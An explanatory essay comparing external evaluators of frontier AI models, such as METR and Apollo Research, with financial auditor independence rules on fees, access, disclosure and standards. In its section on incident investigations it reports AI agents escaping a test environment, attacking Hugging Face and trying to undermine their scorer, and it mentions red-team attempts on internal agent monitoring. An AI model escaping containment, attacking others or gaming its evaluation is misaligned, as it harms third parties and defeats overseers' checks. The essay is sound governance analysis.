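# External evaluators of frontier AI models compared with the independence rules for financial auditors

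## What external evaluators do, and why auditors have independence rules

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers publish claims about how safe their models are, and they hold most of the evidence for those claims. External evaluators are outside organisations that test the models or review the claims, usually with the developer's permission and sometimes with access the public does not have. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Apollo Research, based in London, are two of the best known.

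Investors faced the same problem with company accounts long ago. Managers know much more than outsiders about the state of the business, so outsiders want someone independent to examine the accounts. Lawmakers and regulators have since written detailed rules to keep auditors independent. External evaluators of AI models work under very few such rules. To see what might be missing, readers need to know what the audit rules are for.

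### The financial audit and who pays for it

A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts that ends in a signed opinion on whether they are fairly stated, judged against a published set of accounting standards. Management prepares the accounts. The auditor then gathers evidence by, for example, writing to banks to confirm balances, watching staff count the stock, and tracing a sample of sales back to contracts and payments. If the accounts meet the standards, the auditor gives a clean opinion. It can also give a qualified opinion (fair except for a named problem), give an adverse one (not fair), or decline to give an opinion because it could not get the evidence. Even a clean opinion provides only "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee.

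Shareholders, banks, bondholders, suppliers and pension funds rely on that opinion, but the company being audited hires and pays the auditor. This auditee-pays model gives the company leverage over its auditor.

A client's influence over its auditor usually shows up in judgement calls and rarely resembles a bribe. Accounts depend on many such calls, such as whether a sale belongs to this quarter or the next, or what a doubtful loan is still worth, and many have more than one defensible answer. An auditor who picks the unwelcome answer faces an argument with the client now and may lose the contract next year. If the auditor gives way, the harm falls on strangers, and only later, if the matter comes to light. The partner in charge may have built a career on that one client. The pressure is stronger when the firm also sells the client consulting, because it then has more to lose than the audit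 fee. Concern for the firm's reputation and the threat of lawsuits discourage auditors from giving way, and for a long time many people thought these were enough.

The collapse of Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, did much to end that belief. Its managers used partnerships outside the company's accounts to hide debts and losses. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, gave Enron clean audit opinions year after year. For 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees might one day reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Weeks later, Andersen took Carl Bass, an accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, off Enron matters after Enron complained about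 him. That November, Enron restated several years of profits, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice over the shredding of Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies.

Andersen's $52 million from Enron was well under one per cent of its worldwide revenue, but Enron was the largest client of its Houston office, and the partner who ran the audit owed much of his standing to it. A firm-wide percentage can therefore look harmless while the people who make the judgements depend heavily on one client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for audits of AI companies, cites Enron as an example of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, which was not true of Andersen.

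### What Congress changed in 2002, and who writes the rules now

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act moved the hiring, payment and oversight of a listed company's auditor from management to the audit committee, a board committee of independent directors. It barred auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, and required the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years. A company whose new finance chief had recently worked on its audit had to wait a year before the same firm could audit it again. The act also made it unlawful for a company's officers to coerce or mislead the auditor, and created a public body to inspect audit firms.

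Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors. The Act, and most of what other rule-makers have added since, instead changes who inside the company chooses the auditor, what else the auditor may sell and who checks the auditor. The reforms haven't worked perfectly. Brundage and colleagues point to conflicts of interest that continued after them, and to Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after years of clean audit opinions.

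Five bodies write most of the rules that matter for the comparison:

- The US Congress sets the basic duties in statute, above all in the securities laws and Sarbanes-Oxley.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, decides when an auditor counts as independent. Its test asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of objective and impartial judgement.
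- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the body that Congress created in 2002, sets auditing standards and inspects the firms under the SEC's supervision.
- The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that many countries adopt or adapt. It sorts the threats to independence into self-interest, reviewing one's own work, advocacy for the client, familiarity and intimidation.
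- The European Union has its own, in places stricter, rules for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers.

The SEC's test covers appearance as well as fact. An auditor fails it if an informed investor would have grounds to doubt the auditor's opinion, even without proof that the opinion was biased. This is because an opinion that investors doubt is of little use to them, even when it is right.

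### The kinds of external evaluator

No comparable body decides who may call itself an evaluator of AI models, and the organisations that do the work differ a good deal.

Some evaluators are non-profits funded by donations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It takes no money from AI companies but uses free model access that they provide. It began in 2022 as a project of Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. It became independent in December 2023 and had 20 employees when TIME profiled it soon afterward in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) is a newer non-profit that works on how AI companies should be audited. Miles Brundage of AVERI is the corresponding author of *Frontier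 AI Auditing*.

Apollo Research is an example of a specialist evaluator that developers pay for some of its work. It tests whether models deceive their users or pursue hidden aims. Commercial testing firms sell a wider range of services, often in security. Irregular, for example, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. Both groups face the auditee-pays problem familiar from financial auditing, in which the company being evaluated pays the evaluator.

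Governments also have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues say the two found safety problems before models were released and that developers then fixed them. A public institute doesn't need fees from developers, but it often needs their cooperation because much of this testing is voluntary. Governments also struggle to hire and keep enough people with the right skills, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision.

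Evaluators also differ in their access to models, and these differences don't match the groups above. According to the paper, at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access any paying user has, while a few saw models early or saw anything from inside the company. Those few depend on the developer's goodwill. An evaluator that falls out with a frontier developer loses access to what it studies and has only a handful of other developers to turn to, whereas an auditor who loses a client loses a fee and can look for another client. So an evaluator funded by donations may still feel pressure to please developers, even though it takes no fee from them.

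### The kinds of work

Testing models before release is the oldest kind of external evaluation. The evaluator gets a model days or weeks before the public does and measures what it can do, such as how long a software task it can finish alone, or how often it cheats. METR published results of such tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. By themselves, these tests are more like laboratory measurements than audits, because the evaluator reports what it found under certain conditions and need not judge the developer's claims.

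Reviews of risk reports come closer. In a risk report, a developer argues that its models pose a certain level of danger, and the reviewer judges whether the argument holds. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion but rejected the support Anthropic gave for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too imprecisely worded to show much. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

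An auditor would recognise this situation, in which the figure looks right but the records don't support it. METR, however, published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In a financial audit, that exchange normally happens before the accounts come out, and investors see only the corrected figures. METR's readers could see what Anthropic had first written and what METR had objected to, which is more than most audit opinions include.

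Company-wide assessments examine how a developer uses and controls its AI systems, including unreleased ones, rather than a single model or document. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) set a goal of industry-wide assessments, and the first result was its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered four developers. Evaluators also test companies' defences. In March 2026 a METR employee finished a three-week attempt to get past part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

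Incident investigations are the newest kind of work external evaluators do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what the agents had done. They found that most of the attacking agents were trying to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could undermine it. Platformer noted that this was in vain because the scorer never checked the transcripts. The nearest equivalent in accounting is a forensic inquiry after a fraud, except that OpenAI had let the investigators in.

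### From "not an audit" to published verdicts

In 2024, METR said publicly that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, the OpenAI and Anthropic models it had examined before their release in March 2023, and that it had never meant to claim so. It described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally committed to considering its findings when deciding on release. Its access was also too limited for an audit. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and it never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. METR said that its top priority was the science of evaluation and that it did not need to be an auditor to succeed at that.

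All of that was a fair description of 2023, but it no longer describes what METR does. METR's *Featured Research* includes a dated list of its risk assessments. The twelve entries up to August 2025 are all tests of models, but only three of the ten between October 2025 and September 2026 are. The other seven are reviews of developers' reports or methods, a test of internal monitoring, the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation. Three of the earlier entries, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, carry a note that no company was involved. Anyone can download and test those models, but an evaluator can review a confidential risk report only if the developer shares it.

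The change began in October 2025, when METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic's pilot report was about "sabotage risk", the chance that its models would act on their own in ways that led towards a catastrophe. METR wrote that Anthropic gave it both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, but they also write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Three of their many co-authors work at METR, so their classification is not fully independent, although they state that being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim in the paper.

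In November 2026, after studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff over about 11 weeks, METR concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with a private version and other unpublished data. It wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Checking a company's public account against its confidential records, and telling the public when the account is wrong, is among the most important things an auditor does.

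### Is the comparison fair?

A serious objection to judging evaluators by audit rules is that they are mostly researchers who never promised anyone an audit. METR said so in 2024 and is still careful about it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* pointed out that, before the Hugging Face review began, METR had made clear that the review would be brief, would answer a specific set of questions, and should not be taken for a full inquiry into the causes. Evaluators also have no settled standards on which to base an opinion. An auditor can say that accounts break a rule, but an evaluator who calls a risk "very low" has no agreed scale for doing so. Skilled people are also scarce. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and rules that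 suit an audit firm with tens of thousands of staff could stop a small non-profit from doing the work at all.

Auditors have independence rules because people who cannot see the evidence act on the auditor's word, and people now treat evaluators' reports in much the same way. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as a suitable outside evaluator to place inside AI companies. Later that month, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents. Six House members from both parties have proposed that developers of the most powerful models have them audited for security by independent auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after a serious incident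 and bring in outsiders "like METR". They complained that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion.

The November report is the clearest example of this reliance. METR published it when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest such offering ever. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the work had begun earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating, and that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed his statement in full. There is no need to doubt him, but anyone thinking of buying the shares could read METR's verdict on a risk report alongside an auditor's opinion on the accounts, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects them only when they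 rely on the auditor's opinion.

Evaluators could state more prominently that their work is not an audit, but this would help only slightly. Auditors have explained for decades that a clean opinion does not rule out fraud, yet much of the public still believes that it does, a problem the profession calls the expectations gap. METR has also changed how it describes itself. Its conflict-of-interest statement now gives the highest priority to accurate and impartial assessments of companies, and Painter has called the organisation accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". The US Supreme Court used similar language in 1984, when it described the auditor's role as that of a "public watchdog".

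The objection still holds for part of the work. When a researcher measures a model and publishes the number and the method, others can check at least part of the work, and audit rules would add little beyond disclosure of who paid and who provided access. The objection is much weaker when an evaluator sees confidential evidence and tells the public whether it supports a developer's claim. Readers can't repeat that work, so they have to trust the evaluator, and they have good reason to ask what the developer could have done to the evaluator if the answer had been unwelcome.

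## Setting up the comparison: documents to collect and how to grade a safeguard

An evaluator's report rarely contains everything a reader needs to judge how independent the evaluator was. The developer knows some of the missing facts, others are in a contract, and the two sides publish only what they choose, often months apart. The first step is therefore to collect the documents for one engagement, meaning one agreed evaluation with its own scope, access, dates and terms.

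Each engagement needs its own file, because an evaluator often does several pieces of work for the same few developers, and a reader may otherwise credit one piece with access that the evaluator had only for another. For example, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: one on 20 October about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), and one on 5 November about automated research. On 22 October, METR also published the results of a three-week attempt by a METR staff member and one from Redwood Research to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its own agents.

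### Which documents to gather

The first document to collect is the evaluator's report, and its most important part is the statement on access. A useful statement gives the exact model version, the dates, the internal documents and staff the evaluator could consult, anything it requested but did not get, and whether the developer read a draft. The best statements also explain how the evaluator's relationship with the developer affected the work. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said that it had set a fairly high bar for objecting to the companies' redactions and had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also said that in some cases it had left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and its disclosure lets readers judge how much those choices matter.

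The next document to collect is the system card, which the developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards, or the risk report if the evaluator reviewed one. The reader should check whether the developer's account of the evaluation matches the evaluator's, including the model version and the caveats. If the evaluator published nothing, the developer's summary is the only account available and deserves less trust.

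The evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy shows what the report should disclose. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the remaining ones in its reports on companies. If such a report doesn't mention any conflicts, a reader can't tell whether METR checked and found none or left them out. A sentence saying that there were no conflicts would remove that doubt.

Contract terms are the hardest to get. Developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues, although OpenAI has published some excerpts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside developers, lists four areas that an agreement should address: access rights, security and the handling of information, the evaluator's independence and conflicts of interest, and legal protection for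 the evaluator. A reader without the contract can check which of these areas the published documents mention.

The security terms deserve a close reading because they can also affect independence. The paper suggests measures such as company-managed laptops, session limits, escorted access, activity logs and terms for revoking access. Each has a good security reason, but together they could let a developer watch what an evaluator looks at and end the evaluator's access. The paper warns that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment.

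The last item is any standard that either side claims to follow, with its version number. "Industry best practice" does not count as a standard. Readers should also save dated copies of web pages, since organisations revise them and not all of them mark the changes. METR did mark one change to its page about itself, with a footnote explaining that it had removed an item from a list of things AI systems could not yet do, because they now can.

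Some facts will not be available for the comparison. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover unreleased models, METR's funding and its relationships with developers. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers are unlikely to share unreleased models on looser terms, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from counting the engagements that began and never led to a report.

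### Five grades for a safeguard

With the documents in hand, a reader can list the safeguards and grade how firmly each one holds. Suppose a developer is to show an evaluator all its own test results on the danger under review. That promise could come in any of five grades:

- Legal rule: a statute requires it. British company law, for example, gives auditors a right of access to a company's books at all times, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads them about something important commits a crime. The company and the auditor can't agree to drop the rule.
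- Contract term: the developer has signed an agreement to do it. The evaluator could sue, but it probably won't if it hopes to see the next model. The two sides can also change the term without telling anyone.
- Published policy: the developer says on its website that it does this. The evaluator may have no right to insist, and the developer can rewrite the page tomorrow. Outsiders can still notice a breach and complain.
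- Habit: the developer has done it the last few times. If it stops, it breaks no promise, and outsiders may never find out.
- Absent: nothing shows that the developer does it or has agreed to.

At each step down, fewer people can hold the developer to the promise, and the developer faces milder consequences for breaking it. Access given only out of habit is not secure. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* records that companies gave METR non-public access and computing credits for its early pilots but no commitment on future access, so any of them could have refused the next time without breaking a promise.

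The grade doesn't measure how much a safeguard promises, so the reader should also record the exact wording. For instance, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice, and a contract that names the model version and the number of days may protect an evaluator better. A term in a secret contract may bind the developer firmly, but a reader who has not seen it has to rely on someone else's account, and should grade it no higher than a published policy.

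A safeguard graded "absent" may exist but be unreported. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which studied evaluation projects from public documents, gave the same warning about its use of "not documented." Still, a safeguard that outsiders cannot see gives them no reason to rely on the report, and the developer or evaluator can correct the grade by publishing the term.

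### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have begun to write down the conditions they need. The AI Evaluator Forum, which describes itself as a collaborative network of leading independent evaluation organisations, launched publicly in San Diego at an event presented by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists staff of METR, AVERI, the RAND Corporation and SecureBio among the speakers. The forum's first standard is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Version 1 is dated 4 December 2025, and its lead authors are Stosz, Elmgren and Foster. Conrad Stosz is a former acting director of the US government's CAISI.

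It is less clear who has adopted AEF-1 than who wrote it. METR's *Careers* page says that METR contributed to the standard, but neither contributing to it nor speaking at its launch commits an evaluator to meeting it in every engagement. A reader should look for a statement in the evaluator's report that the engagement met AEF-1, and which version it met.

Adan and colleagues summarise the standard as a set of conditions on access, resources, time, analytic autonomy and openness about methods. The table lists them beside the closest audit rules, which are American.

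| Subject | Condition in AEF-1 | Closest audit rule | What the audit rule adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | At least open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internal workings | If a client's restrictions keep the auditor from evidence it needs, the auditor must qualify its opinion or decline to give one (PCAOB) | Readers see a consequence in the opinion itself |
| Resources | Enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests | A listed company must pay the auditor what its audit committee considers appropriate (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Independent directors set the amount, not managers |
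| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | The auditor must tell the audit committee about serious difficulties, including an unreasonably short deadline (PCAOB) | Someone above management hears about the pressure |
| Autonomy | The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of results | A company's officers and directors may not coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor (Sarbanes-Oxley) | The SEC can take action against the person who applied the pressure |
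| Methods | The evaluator is open about how it worked | The auditor must keep records that an experienced outsider could follow, for seven years (PCAOB) | Inspectors can read the records |

Most of the audit rules involve a third party with some power over the outcome, such as the audit committee, the SEC or the PCAOB's inspectors, while AEF-1's conditions concern only the evaluator and the developer. AEF-1 may serve the public better on methods, though, because an evaluator that explains its methods in public lets any competent reader look for mistakes, whereas an auditor's detailed records go to inspectors and stay confidential.

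The five conditions protect the evaluator's work more than the evaluator. An organisation that owned shares in the developer, or earned most of its income from it, could satisfy every row of the table. Adan and colleagues' summary includes no condition on fees, shareholdings, job moves or length of service. Anyone drafting an engagement should therefore check AEF-1's own wording on those points and write separate terms for any it doesn't cover, rather than assume that "AEF-1 compliant" covers them.

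Adan and colleagues also argue that AEF-1 applies to an evaluator that already has enough access to be assessed, and leaves open whether that evaluator could get such access on its own terms and keep it. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and were credited as co-authors. The tests ran on the platform of the institutes leading the exercise, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model itself or had a right to rerun the tests later. Among the African projects, teams that designed their own evaluations but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues assigned these categories using their own judgement, and the sample is small. Even so, METR and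 Apollo Research are in a similar position when they design their own tests but need a developer's permission to run them on an unreleased model.

The same paper also objects that the organisations drafting standards like AEF-1 have mostly been ones that already had the means to meet them.

There is little sign that anyone checks compliance with AEF-1. In January 2026, a month after the standard came out, Brundage and colleagues still listed an accreditation programme for auditors and a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" as things yet to be created. For now, an evaluator's claim to meet AEF-1 counts as a published policy at best. Writing the standard into the contract would raise the claim by one grade.

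### The developers' account of good practice

Developers have also described how outside assessments should work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a technical report on third-party assessments on 4 August 2025.

The report covers three kinds of work. An assessor can confirm the developer's own results by rerunning tests, checking that the tests measure what they should, or following the argument from the results to the safety conclusion. It can test how robust a safety claim is with its own methods or by attacking the safeguards as a criminal might. It can also supplement the developer's staff by designing tests for internal use and adding capacity in busy periods. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may combine these.

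An organisation that helps design a developer's tests and later confirms their results is reviewing its own work, which is one of the threats to independence in the accountants' ethics code. The Forum sets no limit on one organisation doing both.

The Forum wants assessors to have independent judgement, but independence is not among the four principles it treats as fundamental, which are rigour, expertise, appropriate access and security. It sets no terms for fees, publication or what happens when a developer ends an engagement, and it leaves funding models and rules for sharing findings to future work. Its approach differs from financial auditing in two other ways. It says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary", which raises the question of who decides what is necessary. And it says a company's own employees could carry out some open-ended assessments, if they are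 independent enough of the teams that did the original testing. Financial auditing has internal auditors too, but nobody accepts their work as a substitute for the outside auditor's opinion.

The Forum said its report described practices that its members used or were considering and did not prescribe standards. It also excluded broader AI auditing from the report. The report commits no company to anything, so if a developer cites only this report as evidence of a safeguard, the safeguard should be graded as a habit at most.

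### When to adapt an audit rule

Some audit rules would fail or do harm if copied word for word into an agreement with an AI evaluator. It helps to identify the pressure a rule was meant to counter, then look for an agreement term that counters the same pressure in AI evaluation.

The biggest difference is that AI evaluators have no settled criteria for a safe model. They usually work out the criteria with the client for each engagement, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, which draws on interviews with people in the business. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps to define what "good" means every time. Much of her work concerns finished products, such as AI in cars, but frontier models have no agreed criteria either. Strictly banning evaluators from helping to write the criteria they later apply would therefore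 stop much useful work. A workable rule would require the evaluator to publish the criteria before seeing the results and to say who proposed them. METR did something similar in July 2026, when it set out the questions that an outside investigation of an AI incident should answer and the access this might require.

Materiality is harder to apply to safety claims. Auditors concentrate on errors large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. They often start from a rule of thumb such as five per cent of pre-tax profit, though the SEC's staff has warned against relying on a percentage alone. A safety claim has no equivalent of pre-tax profit. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". With no threshold for judging whether the mistake was large, METR had to ask whether correcting it would change the conclusion.

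Evaluators make such judgements anyway, and METR's decision to leave out some unflattering claims was partly one of them. Auditors must list the non-trivial errors they find and show the audit committee those that management did not correct. An evaluator could keep a similar list of the points it left out and give it to the developer's board or to a second evaluator. This would require no agreed threshold and would make it harder for a developer to talk an evaluator out of one small criticism after another.

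The shortage of skilled people affects other rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, people who combine AI skills with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity are rare and hard to identify. Shea Brown, who founded the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't really judge who is legitimate. A rule that forced developers to change evaluators every few years could therefore replace a competent evaluator with a weak one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators subcontract or form consortia where they lack expertise. This could also help with independence, since two organisations are harder to influence than one. The shortage is a reason to relax rules that shrink the pool of evaluators, but evaluators should still disclose who pays them.

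Models also change faster than accounts. An auditor examines a year that has ended, whose figures no longer change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. An annual opinion like an auditor's would then be out of date for most of the year. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, check again after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

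Many audit rules don't depend on these differences, which matters because developers could use the differences as an excuse to weaken every rule. Fathom argues that the institutions of the older professions, including independence rules and accreditation, translate well to AI even though most of the technical methods do not. Even without a science of measurement, an evaluator can disclose that its staff own shares in the developer, and a developer can say whether it edited the report even if its model recently changed.

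## Who pays the evaluator and what is disclosed

An investor in a listed American company can look up what it paid its auditor in each of the last two years, but readers of an AI evaluation can rarely find out what the developer paid the evaluator. Several evaluators have published policies on taking developers' money. These policies differ a lot, and few include amounts.

### What the audit rules require

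US companies disclose audit fees under Item 14 of Form 10-K, the annual report they file with the SEC. According to *Information Required in a Proxy Statement*, by the accounting firm BDO, a company reports what its main auditor billed in each of the last two fiscal years in four categories: audit fees, audit-related fees, tax fees and all other fees. Audit-related fees cover work such as auditing the staff pension plan or examining the books of a business the client wants to buy. The split shows investors how much the auditor earns from the client for work other than the audit. Enron paid its auditor more for such work than for the audit.

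The company makes this disclosure, not the auditor, and it does so in a document for which the SEC can hold it to account.

The SEC bars auditors from providing any service to an audit client for a contingent fee, even tax advice unrelated to the audit. An auditor that does so is no longer independent. The SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, which contains its independence rule (Rule 2-01), defines a contingent fee as one that the client owes only if a specified result is reached, or whose amount depends on the result. Fees may still vary with the complexity of the work.

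In 2004 Donald Nicolaisen, then the SEC's chief accountant, explained the reasoning behind the ban on contingent fees in a letter to the accounting profession's ethics committee, which the SEC published as *Office of the Chief Accountant* (2004). If an auditor gives a client tax advice in return for 30 per cent of the tax saved, both gain more from a larger saving, and the auditor must then judge whether the client's accounts state its taxes fairly. Nicolaisen said the ban doesn't automatically apply to a bonus if the client alone decides whether to pay it after the work is over. But he told audit committees to be careful, because the auditor would want a large bonus and a displeased client could withhold it. Any understanding that tied the bonus to results, even "a wink and a nod", would break the rule.

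Rule 2-01 sets no percentage threshold for fee dependence, the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. The international ethics code and EU law both set a threshold of 15 per cent, but with different consequences.

Under the IESBA's code, if a listed company or other "public interest entity" accounts for more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must consider whether an outside accountant should review the audit before the firm signs the second year's opinion. It must also make sure the public is told of the dependence. If the share stays above 15 per cent, the firm must resign after its fifth opinion. It may continue only if there is a compelling reason in the public interest and it meets certain conditions, according to *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024), published by South Africa's audit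 regulator, IRBA.

The EU's 2014 audit regulation applies when an auditor receives more than 15 per cent of its total fees from one client for three years in a row. The auditor must then tell the client's audit committee and discuss the threat to its independence, and the committee considers an outside review of the audit. If the share stays above 15 per cent, the committee decides whether the auditor can continue, for at most two more years.

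Neither test treats a high share as proof of bias. Each brings in someone from outside and eventually sets an end date.

### Evaluators that charge developers

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks clients to pay "fair market value", and argues that evaluation should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome, as the SEC's ban on contingent fees requires of auditors. It also refuses other grants or investments from any organisation for which it runs evaluations, or expects to. Without this second rule, a developer could pay a modest fee for the evaluation and reward a favourable result with a research grant. Apollo describes the arrangement as its approach for now, until the field reaches a state in which other ways of paying look promising.

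FAR.AI, a research non-profit that tests models' safeguards, charges developers market rates where practical and gives discounts to non-profits and public bodies. *We are committed to transparency* limits FAR.AI's revenue from all for-profit developers combined to 10 per cent of its annual total. This is much stricter than either 15 per cent test, because those tests apply to each client separately. The limit also covers money from charities acting on a developer's behalf. FAR.AI promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for developers, and it publishes its tax filings.

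SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, charges for some engagements to cover its costs and takes no payment for others. It promises to disclose its funding, or lack of it, in every public report, and it accepts no funding that depends on its results. It presents these commitments as how it meets AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, and lists minimising conflicts of interest among the standard's headings. AEF-1 therefore addresses this issue more fully than the summary by Adan and colleagues suggests. But an evaluator can keep a promise to disclose its funding without stating the amount.

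Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety. It describes them only as civil society and commercial organisations with relevant expertise, and doesn't name them. Readers therefore can't check who was paid, what else they do for Google or whether they have any policy on fees. Financial auditors sign their opinions, so readers know who they are.

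Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress and also runs paid evaluations, comes closest to publishing accounts of its funding. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, nearly all with the date and exact sum. The list of paid work names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as clients and describes each job, but it gives no amounts, and Epoch may leave out engagements under $30,000.

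In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch had built. Epoch revealed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that its contract had restricted it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Anyone drafting an engagement can avoid the same restriction by checking that the confidentiality clause lets the evaluator say who is paying.

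### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR takes no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Its donors include foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute. The first large sum was about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million, raised in six months. Commitments may be paid over several years, so this figure doesn't show METR's annual income.

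METR has also become stricter about whose donations it accepts. In *FYI*, an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, though it excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding. It cited this openness as an example of how it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Without the words "at their direction", a wealthy employee could still give through a fund that someone else formally controls.

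The old limit was weak because an evaluator that gets 40 per cent of its money from employees of the companies it examines depends on people whose wealth may rise and fall with those companies' share prices. An auditor in that position would have trouble convincing a reasonable investor that it was independent.

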